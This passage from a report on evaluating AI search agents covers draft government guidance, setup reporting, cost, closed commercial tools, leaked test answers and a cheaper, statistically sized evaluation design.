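Government guidance is still at an early stage. CAISI released an initial public draft of its voluntary practices, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft covers language models and agent systems, from choosing a benchmark to reporting results. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft tells evaluators to state the intended use of a result and what the test measures, and singles out internet access as an especially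 consequential choice. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) says the draft treats the harness, budgets and stopping conditions as settings of the test protocol. A best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), excludes agentic evaluations and refers readers to the NIST draft and METR's example protocol.

Papers vary in how fully they report their setup. Wang, Jin and colleagues specify their search service, page reader, agent tools and reasoning effort, and say they ran the tests over a few days in August 2026. They ran each agent three times and report the spread between runs, which was 0.2 to 1.6 points. Their description of the setup doesn't mention a step limit, blocked sites or how the harness handles a full context, any of which could change the scores by more than that spread.

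Developers also disclose different information. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 listed blocked sites and corrected scores, while OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra described context settings. Two documents are too few to generalize about the industry, but a reader comparing the two companies' search agents would need both kinds of information from each.

### Cost, closed tools and published answers

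Cost is the objection most likely to stop an evaluator. Zhang and colleagues spent $215.79 on 1,800 attempts at coding problems, or about 12 cents each. Kapoor and colleagues paid about $1.84 per attempt. At those prices, the invented example would cost between $1,700 and $26,500, and it could cost well above that with the most expensive current models. The closed-book and oracle runs are cheaper than the rest because they involve no searching. A better harness doesn't have to cost more. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the improved harness used fewer tokens than the minimal one, so it cost $66.50 over all three models, compared with $71.02.

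Closed search tools are harder to work with because outsiders can't change how a commercial agent ranks results. Wang and colleagues could see only the agent's answer, a summary and the addresses it had visited. They checked for leaks by comparing each question with the text of those pages and then reading the matches. For one agent, Valyu, they report no score without search. Han and colleagues used Perplexity's agents for most of their experiments because its interface let them block sites, restrict the search to one site and filter by date. In mid-2025, they found that the interfaces of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had too few of these controls to repeat the full set of conditions.

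An outsider who tests a closed agent can still make a claim about the system as it was on a given date. Using new questions reduces the risk that the model remembers the answers or that they have leaked. An older version of the product can serve as a rough control if the company still offers it. Wang and colleagues propose giving all agents the same collection to search, which would allow claims about the models but would replace the search engine that customers are paying for.

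Publishing trajectories can expose test data, because a trajectory may contain the question, the answer and the address of a leaked copy. Han and colleagues warn that shared search logs can spread test data beyond its original source, but they released their complete logs so that others could check their work. They also asked for several leaked copies to be removed or restricted, and acknowledge that this may make their results harder to reproduce.

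Partial disclosure can keep most of the benefit of full disclosure. An evaluator can publish the queries, settings and scores with question numbers in place of the questions, and give the full trajectories to an auditor under an agreement. For closed agents, Han and colleagues suggest releasing summaries of the trajectories. If the list of blocked sites would lead people to the answers, the evaluator can share it only with the auditor, as long as the report includes the number and kinds of sites. Restricting access to the test itself helps less, since people may repost it.

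### A cheaper design

An evaluator with a small budget can run two models on 200 questions, once in each of two environments and once closed-book. That takes 1,200 attempts and costs between about $140 and $2,200 at the prices above. The second environment should differ from the first in whatever seems most likely to favour one model, which is often the retriever for a search agent with a fixed corpus.

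More questions are a better use of money than more runs. With n questions and k runs of each,

SE² = (V₁ + V₂/k) / n

where V₁ is the variance of the true differences between questions and V₂ the variance from run to run. Doubling n halves both parts, while doubling k halves only the second. Repeated runs make sense once the benchmark has no more questions to offer, as in the invented example.

Auditors can save time by reading only the runs with correct answers, because a leak that ended in a wrong answer can't have inflated the score. A sample of 30 questions in the oracle condition is enough to reveal a badly broken answer key, but not to compare the models.

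This design reduces precision. If s is about 0.55 for single runs, the interval for a lead extends nearly 8 points on either side, and the interval for a change in the lead is wider. The design could detect a 13-point change, like the one between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on BrowseComp-Plus. It would probably miss a 5-point change, and evaluators should report this limit.
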